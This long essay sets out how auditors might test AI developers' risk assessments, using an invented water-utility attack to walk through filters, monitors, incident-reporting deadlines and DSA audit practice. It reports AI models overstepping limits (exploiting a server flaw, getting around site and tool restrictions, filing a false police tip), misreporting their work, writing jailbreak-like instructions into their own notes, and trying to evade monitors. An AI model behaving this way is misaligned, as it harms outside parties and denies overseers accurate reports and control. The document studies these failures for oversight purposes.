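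The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that sites had restricted, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It described most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Anthropic thought that in the case of the tip, the model was probably producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

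The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They had found no unauthorised access to their systems, and the tip never reached investigators because their website had marked it as spam. They said their safeguards had limited the impact but did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

Anthropic's assessment of the harm is reasonable for the cases it found. But the police's spam filter stopped the false tip, and nobody there knew about the tip until Anthropic told them. Anthropic can't count that filter as a control in an assessment, since the next organisation to receive false information may not have one. The delay is also more worrying than the harm. If a developer took 72 days to notice the three-week attack in the water case, it would find out long after the region had lost its water.

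The company ended the testing process, briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the company told the police it had added a validation step for future tests. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This preventive control is probably the most effective of these steps for tests, but it does not cover models that customers connect to the internet.

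OpenAI has had similar delays. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that an unreleased model inserted instructions resembling jailbreaks into its own working notes on July 18, and OpenAI discovered this on August 9. In another case, a model used access keys that other people had exposed online, and OpenAI found out ten days later. The company has since introduced a framework meant to help it publish such cases sooner, even before it fully understands the cause.

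### Looking inside the model

Most monitors of AI behaviour read what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. This works less well if the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

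Monitors based on interpretability research examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They might reveal an intention that the model never states. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors on its products, but in December 2026 its interpretability team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The developer in the water case could still add such a monitor, since it might catch cases that a text-based monitor misses. As with the filters, the developer should test both monitors together and count only the extra cases that the new one catches.

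### When a developer must report an incident

Once a developer detects an incident, it may have to report it to a government. The deadlines below come from SB 53 as enacted in September 2025, the RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, and the July 2025 version of the European Code. An auditor should use the text in force during the period under review.

| Rule | What is reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
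| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to produce this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
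| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Almost the same list | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

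The false police tip would almost certainly not have been reportable under either state law, because nobody was hurt and it didn't show that catastrophic risk had increased. The water attack is less clear, because the developer could argue that the state laws' condition on human oversight means no report is due, even if 70 people are killed or seriously injured. The European Code names critical infrastructure, so a long outage is much more likely to be reportable under it. If the developer stopped the criminals before they cut off the water, it would probably not have to report the attempt in California or New York, even though the attempt might reveal a serious weakness in its filters.

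These deadlines also depend on detection, because they start only when the developer learns of the incident. A company with poor monitoring can therefore fail to notice an incident for months and still meet the deadline. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### What a quiet year proves

A year without detected incidents is better evidence that a developer's controls work if its monitors are good at detecting misuse. Suppose three criminal groups successfully misuse the model in a year. If the developer has a 10% chance of detecting each one, it has a 73% chance of detecting none of them. If it has a 90% chance of detecting each one, the chance of detecting none is 0.1%. Detecting nothing all year is therefore strong evidence against three cases of misuse if the monitors are good, but very weak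 evidence if they are poor. A developer that has never tested its monitors doesn't know which applies.

This problem has arisen in practice at Anthropic. The company began its July review only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the day the review began. Until then, Anthropic could have reported that it knew of no break-ins by its models during tests, although the first had happened in January.

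A falling number of incidents can mislead in the same way. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or bad behaviour in 2.15% of the working summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during training. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27%. The newer model may well behave better, but its written reasoning is also harder to monitor. An auditor should therefore ask whether the share of such summaries that the monitors miss had changed before accepting that the behaviour became eight times rarer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company uses such flags to investigate how training causes bad behaviour and to help decide how training should proceed, so a rising miss rate could also affect those decisions.

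The remedy is to test the monitors on known cases. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. Recorded incidents are an easier test than they appear, because someone has already detected each one. The developer in the water case would also need simulated attacks by people who had not seen its monitoring rules. Auditors can also plant their own test events.

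## How much risk remains, and who may accept it?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls shown to work. An estimate applies only to one version of the system with one set of controls, so it goes out of date when the developer replaces the model or changes a filter.

For the water attack, the developer multiplies the inherent risk, an invented 0.015 extra billion-dollar events a year, by the share of attempts that get past both filters. Suppose it has said in advance that it will tolerate at most 0.001 such events a year, or one every 1,000 years, which is also an invented figure.

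| How the developer estimates the share that passes | Share | Residual risk a year | One extra event every | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It assumes the filters are independent | 3% | 0.00045 | 2,200 years | Yes |
| It tests each filter alone and multiplies the results | 4.9% | 0.0007 | 1,400 years | Yes |
| It tests the filters together | 7.85% | 0.0012 | 850 years | No |

The model, the criminals and the utilities are the same in every row, and the result depends on whether the filters share a weakness. A developer that never tested the filters together would release the model believing it had met its limit. Halving the second filter's misses would close the gap, because 6.4% of attempts would then pass and the limit allows about 6.7%.

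The calculation assumes that monitoring stops no attacks. If a monitor stopped 36% of the attacks that got past the filters, as in the earlier invented example, the residual risk would fall from 0.0012 to about 0.00075, which is within the limit. But the developer could count this reduction only after testing the monitor on attacks that had already passed both filters, because a request disguised well enough to pass the filters may also get past the monitor.

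### What happens to the attackers who are blocked

A filter removes the model's help, but the criminals can still attack. A blocked group has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of success that it had without the model. At 20 attempts a year, with one success in four costing over $1 billion, this baseline produces 0.005 such events a year, and no filter on the model can lower it. If 7.85% of attempts get past the filter, the region faces about 0.0062 events a year in total, or one every 162 years.

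A developer could easily understate the remaining risk by multiplying the total risk with the unfiltered model, 0.02 events a year, by 7.85%. That calculation assumes that every blocked group gives up. The result, about 0.0016 events a year, is less than a third of the risk that existed before anyone built the model, which would mean that releasing the model had made the region safer.

The entry should therefore give both the 0.0012 that the model adds and the 0.0062 that residents face. If blocked criminals could turn to a rival's model, their chance of success would be higher than 1 in 1,000, which is the basis of the marginal-risk argument.

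### Ways of stating the result

The residual risk of 0.0012 is a central estimate. In the invented ranges used earlier, the model's contribution to each attempt could be ten times lower or higher, so the residual risk could be anywhere from 0.00012 to 0.012. Even if the filters were independent, the top of the range would be 0.0045, still well over the limit. The independence assumption therefore changes the result only if the developer compares its central estimate with the limit, so a tolerance has to specify which estimate it applies to.

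| Form | Invented statement for the water attack | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Number with an interval | 0.0012 a year, between 0.00012 and 0.012 | Each input, the arithmetic, and whether the interval covers the known uncertainties |
| Upper bound | No more than 0.012 a year | Whether the evidence rules out anything worse |
| Band | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year | Whether the estimate belongs in the band, and whether the developer fixed the bands beforehand |
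| Words | "Very low" | Whether the developer defined the words beforehand; if not, only the argument behind them |

An upper bound is probably the best way to state residual risk for a decision, because it commits the developer to ruling out anything higher. It can mislead readers who mistake it for the expected result. If risk is reported as a band, it can rise substantially and stay in the same band.

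Companies mostly describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's policy doesn't define a scale for the ratings in its Risk Reports, so an auditor can't show that a risk is above "very low".

OpenAI's framework for regulators sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 2 model gives small organisations, such as the water criminals, substantial help by removing obstacles to larger operations. But a model's tier would be the same with strong filters or none, so the tier gives little information about residual risk. OpenAI assesses that risk with an overall judgement of whether it is "within acceptable levels", with a safety margin of unstated size. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, and an auditor could check past decisions for this.

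### An unknown risk is not a zero

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a method for connecting test results to decisions about releasing AI systems. The name stands for Risk-Based Evaluability Design. For harm that begins with a technical failure, the formula is:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity

Suppose an AI agent that runs a utility's pumps wrongly orders a shutdown in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. Staff fail to override 1 in 50 of those orders, and each resulting outage costs $2 million on average. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $4 per decision. If the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, that comes to $400,000. Better supervision would reduce this loss without making the agent more accurate, so a developer could not determine the risk from the agent's error rate alone.

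The formula doesn't fit the water attack, because the model may do exactly what the criminals ask. For misuse, Srivastava instead multiplies the chance of an attempt, the chance that it succeeds against the controls, and the expected severity. Attackers react to controls, so the result holds only for the version of the system and the level of effort that the developer tested. An average can hide a possible disaster, so the method also requires at least one stress scenario for each severe or irreversible harm. Each scenario gives the loss in a bad but plausible case, without requiring its probability.

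One R-BED rule requires a developer to record residual risk as an upper bound or state that it cannot give one, and never to silently treat the risk as zero. Suppose the developer in the water case has not tested its filters on the route that contractors use. Leaving that route out of the total would in effect count its risk as zero. Under R-BED, the developer would have to mark the claim as unresolved, and it could not fully release the model while an unresolved claim concerned a severe harm. Buying insurance wouldn't count as reducing the harm, because residents would still lose their water.

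If nobody has tested two controls together, the method requires the developer to use the widest range that their separate results allow. The invented filters miss 14.5% and 33.5% of attempts when tested alone, so the share that passes both could be anything from zero to 14.5%. At the top of that range, the residual risk is about 0.0022, more than twice the limit.

Even with no failures, a developer needs 299 trials to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. To show at the same confidence that fewer than 6.7% of water attacks pass the filters, it would need about 44 realistic attempts, all of them blocked. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of blocking all 44 would be only 26%, so the developer should plan a longer test that allows for a few failures.

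R-BED is a proposal by a single author, Srivastava, published in November 2026, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated any of it empirically. Much of it, including the split into failure, harm and severity, comes from earlier work. A developer with poor tests could follow every rule and still have an unsafe system. But the rule against silent zeros needs little validation, since it only stops a developer from claiming something it doesn't know.

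### Where a tolerance comes from

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the method against which SaferAI later scored companies. The method links a developer's risk tolerance to its model's capability and the strength of its controls, so that setting any two determines the third.

In the water case, a tolerance of 0.001 and an inherent risk of 0.015 mean the filters must block at least 93.4% of attempts. If a new model doubled the inherent risk to 0.03, the filters would have to block 96.7%. If the developer couldn't improve on the 92.15% that its filters block now, it would have to keep the inherent risk below about 0.0127 by limiting what the model can do. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will typically have to limit their models in this way, because they have few strong controls against the worst risks.

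In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, would require a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. They concede that linking a test score to real-world risk in this way is still difficult.

In aviation, the regulator sets the limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the limits for AI, through a democratic process. Until they do, developers should publish their own limits, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

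Setting a tolerance for a single scenario can also hide how much risk the developer poses in total. If the developer had 30 scenarios, each with a residual risk of 0.001 a year, it would expect a billion-dollar event about every 33 years. Campos and colleagues therefore treat the tolerance as a limit on total risk, which the developer divides among its scenarios. The same problem arises across the industry, because the public bears the combined risk from all companies.

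Safety engineers in Britain also use a principle called ALARP, which requires an organisation to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the organisation first tries to remove the hazard, then reduces what it can't remove, and may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a third filter without the shared weakness would cost the water developer $1 million a year, including the cost of wrongly blocking honest users. It would lower the residual risk from 0.0012 to about 0.00035, preventing expected losses of at least $800,000 a year before counting any deaths. The cost is slightly higher than the financial benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it, so the developer should probably add the filter.

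The two approaches work best together. Under ALARP alone, a developer could accept a very large risk because reducing it would be expensive. Adding a tolerance limits that risk, and ALARP gives the developer a reason to keep improving once it is under the limit.

### Are the numbers just guesses?

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Tiers* that an expert meeting at Oxford favoured numerical risk estimates where possible. Separate estimates of likelihood and severity show whether a control makes a harm less likely or less severe. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits this approach because organisations already report many incidents. AI will also probably enable minor attacks on weak systems before major attacks on well-defended ones, which would give assessors a chance to correct their estimates.

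Sceptics can reply that the inputs are guesses and that a fixed limit encourages convenient guesses. If the water developer lowered its estimate from 20 attempts a year to 16, the residual risk would drop from 0.0012 to 0.0009 and the model would pass, and nobody could prove that 16 was wrong. Aviation's limits rest on long experience of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have no comparable experience with their systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

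Caputo and colleagues accept some of this. They write that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large, and that the severity of a loss of control over AI is especially hard to estimate. For those risks, they recommend carefully constructed scenarios instead.

The numbers for the water attack are still useful because a reader can see the change from 20 to 16 and ask why it was made. The developer should set such inputs before it sees the results of its filter tests, and an auditor should compare the dated versions. The case for numbers is much weaker for an AI system that might deceive its developer, because the estimate would mostly reflect how much the person making it trusted the system.

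### Who signs

In safety engineering, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Campos and colleagues would give each risk an owner in senior management and have a separate chief risk officer challenge the owners' decisions but not make them. They worry that otherwise deadlines and performance targets will take priority. Few companies describe anything like this. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on having a dedicated executive risk officer, the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75% and three others scored 25%. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

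At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, and need those bodies' approval only if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision.

This chain makes clear who is responsible but separates the roles poorly. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the Responsible Scaling Officer both runs the policy and approves decisions under it. R-BED would require someone other than the business owner to approve a system that could cause severe harm. Anthropic has some checks on the two officers: the Trust can demand an outside review, and at least 200 employees receive the full report. But under the normal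 procedure, the decision may already be in effect by the time the Trust sees the report.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which the company has been rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and doesn't specify who decides when to hold such a review.

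OpenAI will sometimes refuse to accept a risk. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle complex tasks in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

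In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

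The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI even when the company has planned a launch. It is much weaker evidence about how much risk the company accepts, because Jain's statement didn't give the pass mark, how far the model fell short of it, or who made the decision. An auditor would need the pass marks, dated before the tests, and the results for both the model OpenAI held back and the models it released. Otherwise the company could lower the pass mark for its next model without outsiders noticing.

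OpenAI's framework for regulators does require one useful record. When the company accepts a residual risk, it must document why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. For the water attack, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Residual risk | 0.0012 extra billion-dollar events a year; range 0.00012 to 0.012 |
| Tolerance | 0.001 a year for the central estimate, set before testing |
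| Not included | The contractors' route, where nobody has tested the filters |
| Decision | No release until the filters, tested together on every route, block at least 93.4% of attempts |
| Risk owner | The executive responsible for the hosted model |
| Who may grant an exception | The board's risk committee, in writing and for no more than 30 days |
| When to decide again | After six months, or after a new model, a change to either filter, or a successful attack |

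The row on exceptions matters because a company under pressure is more likely to make an exception than to change its published tolerance. If the committee granted an exception, the residual risk would remain 0.0012, and the record should still show that it exceeded the limit.

The water utilities' customers would bear the harm but have no part in any of these decisions. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Anthropic's policy also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

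## Which audit procedure tests each part?

The developer's entry for the water attack has eight parts to test, and no single procedure suits them all. Financial auditors have a standard set of procedures that also works for much of this job. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) defines five of them: inquiry, inspection, observation, confirmation and reperformance. Auditors also recalculate figures and compare figures that ought to agree.

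| Procedure | What the auditor does | Example in the water case |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks who can suspend an account at night |
| Inspection | Reads records, settings or code | Reads the filter's settings for each access route |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a process | Watches a reviewer handle a flagged account |
| Outside confirmation | Gets a fact directly from a third party | Asks the identity firm what it does with doubtful matches |
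| Recalculation | Repeats the arithmetic | Multiplies the inputs to the residual risk again |
| Reperformance | Carries out a test or control independently | Runs the filter tests again |
| Analytical comparison | Compares figures that should agree | Compares the requests that reached the model with those the filter checked |

Inquiry is rarely enough by itself, because an employee who misunderstands the filter will describe it wrongly. Observation can also mislead, because a reviewer may check a flagged account more carefully while an auditor is watching. Auditors therefore usually ask how a control works and then look for records that could contradict the answer.

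### Design and operation

The auditor has to test whether a control would work if it ran as planned, and whether it ran that way throughout the period. A control can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run for its contractors, however well it had designed them. In the water case, a filter might run all year and still miss most attacks because the developer trained it on crude examples.

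Srivastava's R-BED method grades the evidence for a control on four levels. A control is "present" if it exists and someone has recorded it. It is "designed" once someone has reviewed it and considered whether the model could get around it. It is "observed" when its measured performance meets thresholds set before the test, and "verified" when an independent party has checked that evidence. For a severe harm, a developer could count a control only if it was at least "observed". A team that tests its own control can't grade it higher than "observed".

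Even a verified test may apply only to the day it was run. Suppose the filter in the water case was off for 30 days of the year. An auditor who inspects it on one random day has an 8% chance of finding the gap, and inspecting it on 12 random days raises the chance to about 65%. Comparing the daily traffic counts for all 365 days would reveal the gap, if the developer kept them.

### Matching procedures to the parts of an entry

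The table gives one invented claim for each part of the entry.

| Part | Developer's claim | Evidence to request | Procedure | Finding that would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One successful attack in four would cost over $1 billion | Records of past outages, utilities' recovery plans, earlier drafts | Recalculation; confirmation with utilities | The estimate assumes manual operation that the utilities can't provide |
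| Affected parties | The entry covers everyone who depends on the water | Supply maps, notes of consultations | Independent list; confirmation with hospitals | A dialysis clinic is missing |
| Capability contribution | The model raises success from 1 to 4 in 1,000 | Raw test transcripts, tools and number of attempts, the baseline | Reperformance of a sample of tests | The model does much better with more attempts |
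| Harm pathway | The entry lists every credible route | Listed and rejected routes, with reasons | Independent list, then comparison | The developer never considered a credible route |
| Upstream dependencies | Someone has tested every supplier's part in the safeguards | Dependency register, payment records, suppliers' audit reports | Inspection; confirmation with suppliers | Nobody reviews doubtful identity matches |
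| Preventive controls | The filters block at least 93.4% of attempts on every route | Traffic by route, history of settings, raw results | Reperformance with the filters together; comparison of traffic counts | One route bypassed the filters for a month |
| Detective controls | Staff suspend an attacker's account within seven days | Alerts, dismissed warnings, response times | Planted test events; inspection | Staff miss the deadline for a planted event |
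| Residual risk | The model adds at most 0.001 billion-dollar events a year | Dated inputs, calculation and tolerance | Recalculation under less favourable assumptions | The developer lowered an input after seeing the test results |

The auditor should list harm pathways before reading the developer's list, because people who have read a list tend to think along the same lines. The auditor can then estimate how many pathways are missing from both lists, using the formula biologists use to estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the developer lists 15 pathways, the auditor lists 12 and nine appear on both lists, they have found 18 between them. The formula gives an estimated total of 15 × 12 ÷ 9 = 20, so about two are probably missing from both lists. The real number missing is likely to be higher, since teams with similar training tend to overlook the same obscure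 pathways.

The auditor should choose which capability tests to rerun. Rerunning them with the developer's settings shows whether the developer recorded its results accurately, and rerunning them with more attempts, more computing time and better tools shows whether the developer underestimated the model. The auditor should also grade some raw transcripts by hand, since the developer's evaluation code could make the same mistake in every rerun.

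Auditors should use open questions when they confirm a control with a supplier. An identity firm can truthfully say that it checks customers even if nobody reviews the doubtful matches it refers to the developer. If the auditor instead asks what happens to a doubtful match, the firm will describe the referral, and the auditor can then find out that nobody at the developer reviews it. The firm should reply directly to the auditor so that the developer can't edit the answer.

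To measure how much a control such as a filter reduces harm, the auditor can run the same attacks with and without it. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without a control and in 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate of harm is 24 times lower with the control, but a cautious comparison of the highest plausible rate with the control and the lowest plausible rate without it shows a reduction of only somewhat more than half. An auditor would need many more trials to credit the control with the full 24-fold reduction.

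An auditor can use planted events to test the whole chain from the first request to the suspended account. In the earlier invented example, monitoring stops 36% of attacks in time. If the auditor created 20 test accounts that behaved like the criminals, staff would stop only about seven in time. The misuse team should not be told about the exercise, but one or two senior employees should know so that they can prevent anyone from alarming a real utility.

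Recalculation can show how small a change in an estimate would turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the developer estimates 20 attempts a year and improves its second filter so that 6.4% of attempts get through. The residual risk falls to 0.00096 events a year, just inside the limit of 0.001. With 21 attempts, the risk is 0.00101 and the model fails, and with 40 it is almost twice the limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the auditor should report that the pass depends on an estimate that nobody can make to within 5%.

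### The audit risk model

Auditors can't check everything, so they use a formula to help decide how much testing a claim needs:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a claim contains a material error and the auditor fails to report it. An error is material if it is large enough to change a reader's decision. Inherent risk is the chance that the claim contains such an error before the developer checks its own work. Control risk is the chance that those checks don't catch and correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it.

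For a new kind of claim, such as the share of water attacks that the filters block, an auditor might assume that there is an error (1.0). The auditor might also think the developer's checks have an even chance of catching it (0.5), and plan tests that would miss one such error in ten (0.1):

1.0 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%

If the developer had no internal checks, control risk would be 1.0, and the auditor would have to halve detection risk, from 10% to 5%, to keep audit risk at 5%. That would require examining more records. If the error affects 5% of the developer's test records, an auditor who examines 45 random records has a 10% chance of missing all the affected ones, and needs to examine 59 to lower that chance to 5%.

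The 5% is a share of all audits, not of clean reports. In 100 audits like this one, 50 claims would still contain an error when the auditor arrived. The auditor would find 45 of those errors and miss five. The 50 sound claims would also pass, so five of the 55 clean reports, or 9%, would be wrong.

These terms concern errors in the developer's claims, although risk assessors use some of the same words for harm to the world:

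| Word | In the risk assessment | In the audit risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Risk of harm before counting any control | Chance of an error in a claim before any internal check |
| Control | A measure that prevents or detects harm | An internal check that catches errors in claims |
| Detection | Noticing misuse or a failed safeguard | The auditor noticing an error |

An audit risk of 5% therefore gives no information about how dangerous the model is. If the developer claimed that its model added a billion-dollar disaster every ten years, an auditor could confirm the claim with very low audit risk.

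The numbers are also judgements, and multiplying them can give too low a result when several people overlook the same thing. If the developer, its internal reviewers and the auditor all use the same list of access routes, and the list omits one, the internal reviewers and the auditor will almost certainly miss the error. Control risk and detection risk for that error are then both close to 1.0, and audit risk is close to 100%.

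### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the developer replaces its filters, and the new ones block all 300 of the auditor's attempts to get past them. If the filters' true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If one attempt had succeeded, that upper bound would be about 1.6%.

This calculation treats the trials as independent. If the auditor took ten requests and reworded each 30 times, the 300 trials might provide little more evidence than ten would. With no failures in ten trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%.

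The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the sample. If the auditor copied the 300 attempts from past cases of misuse, perhaps only three would resemble what a determined group would send. If the filter stopped all three, the upper bound for attempts of that kind would be 63%. Real attackers also change their approach after each failure and can repeat whatever works, so a filter that stops 99.9% of a random sample could fail every time against a group that has found a way past it.

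The auditor should therefore report two results separately. The first is the failure rate on the sample, along with where the attempts came from. The second is what skilled people found when they searched for a weakness, including how long they searched and what access they had. Their search gives some idea of how much effort an attacker would need, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for real attacks.

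### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The closest working precedent for auditing an AI developer's risk assessment is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires social media platforms, online shops and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Every year, an independent auditor hired by the company checks whether it has complied.

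*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, meaning high but not absolute. Before they begin, they must analyse inherent risk, control risk and detection risk, though the regulation doesn't give a formula for combining the three. Inherent risk here means the risk that the company breaks the law.

Auditors examine how the company identified each risk, how it judged probability and severity, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the people most affected. They also assess whether its safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after the company introduced them. The company must give auditors access to data, staff, premises and relevant subcontractors. An auditor could use nearly all of these procedures and access rights to check the water entry.

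The sampling rule would need changing for AI models. It requires auditors to choose representative samples without interference from the company, which makes sense for checking how a platform treats ordinary users, but a representative sample of an AI model's traffic would contain hardly any serious attacks. The regulation's rule on testing algorithms is also fairly lenient, since tests are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

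For each legal obligation, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If auditors can't reach a conclusion, they must explain why. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
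| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the separate conclusions because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a service had 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would have a 95% chance of at least one failure. A reader therefore learns very little from an overall "negative" about how badly a service did, and has to look at the separate conclusions.

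KPMG describes the change as steady improvement, but it carries out some of these audits itself. The percentages for individual obligations also leave out cases where auditors reached no conclusion, and these gaps matter most for the obligations to assess and reduce risk.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed the conclusions on those obligations in all 19 first-round audits. Most auditors checked procedure, such as whether the company had documented a process and linked each risk to a safeguard. Only X received negative conclusions on those obligations. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on some or all of them because the Commission was already investigating.

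X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions despite an open investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected the risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not provide it when FTI asked. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these obligations and hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. As a result, the second-round figures no longer included FTI's negative conclusions, even though X had not acted on them.

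The auditors who decline to give opinions argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the Act doesn't allow auditors to skip an obligation for this reason, and that scrutiny matters most where a regulator suspects a breach. The Commission's regulation gives the auditors some support, because it lets them explain why they couldn't reach a conclusion. But an auditor never sees all the evidence, and reasonable assurance doesn't require it. An AI auditor who did the same could stop assessing the water developer's filters as soon as a regulator became concerned about them.

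Another weakness is the criteria auditors use. Holznagel found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, mostly copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. In its YouTube audit, EY also declined to give assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, although the recommendation system is one of the main sources of risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to define metrics and criteria themselves. That would avoid the problem of borrowed criteria, but auditors could still exclude the algorithms from their assurance.

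Solarova and colleagues examined how auditors tested algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the service separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures, and their conclusion was positive. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't obtain enough evidence about changes to the recommendation system over the whole period, and their conclusion was less favourable. A company whose auditor is open about the limits of the evidence can thus look worse than one whose auditor is vague. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain better evidence.

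They propose a more direct test, in which auditors create simulated users, control their behaviour and record what the algorithm shows them. For example, an auditor could check whether a platform targets advertising at children by comparing what simulated children and adults see. Planting test accounts in the water case applies the same idea to a monitor.

Published benchmarks also seem to help. In the first round, Meta's auditors accepted users' self-declared age as enough for "reasonable certainty" about who was a child. The Commission then published guidelines on protecting minors, which no longer treat self-declared age alone as sufficient (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*). In the third round, most companies compared their practices with those guidelines, and Snapchat added new risks to its assessment (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About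 the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Some third-round documents had not appeared by December 1.

FTI has also shown that an auditor can reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI disagreed and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. An AI auditor would need to make the same kind of judgement about a weak argument for a "low" rating.

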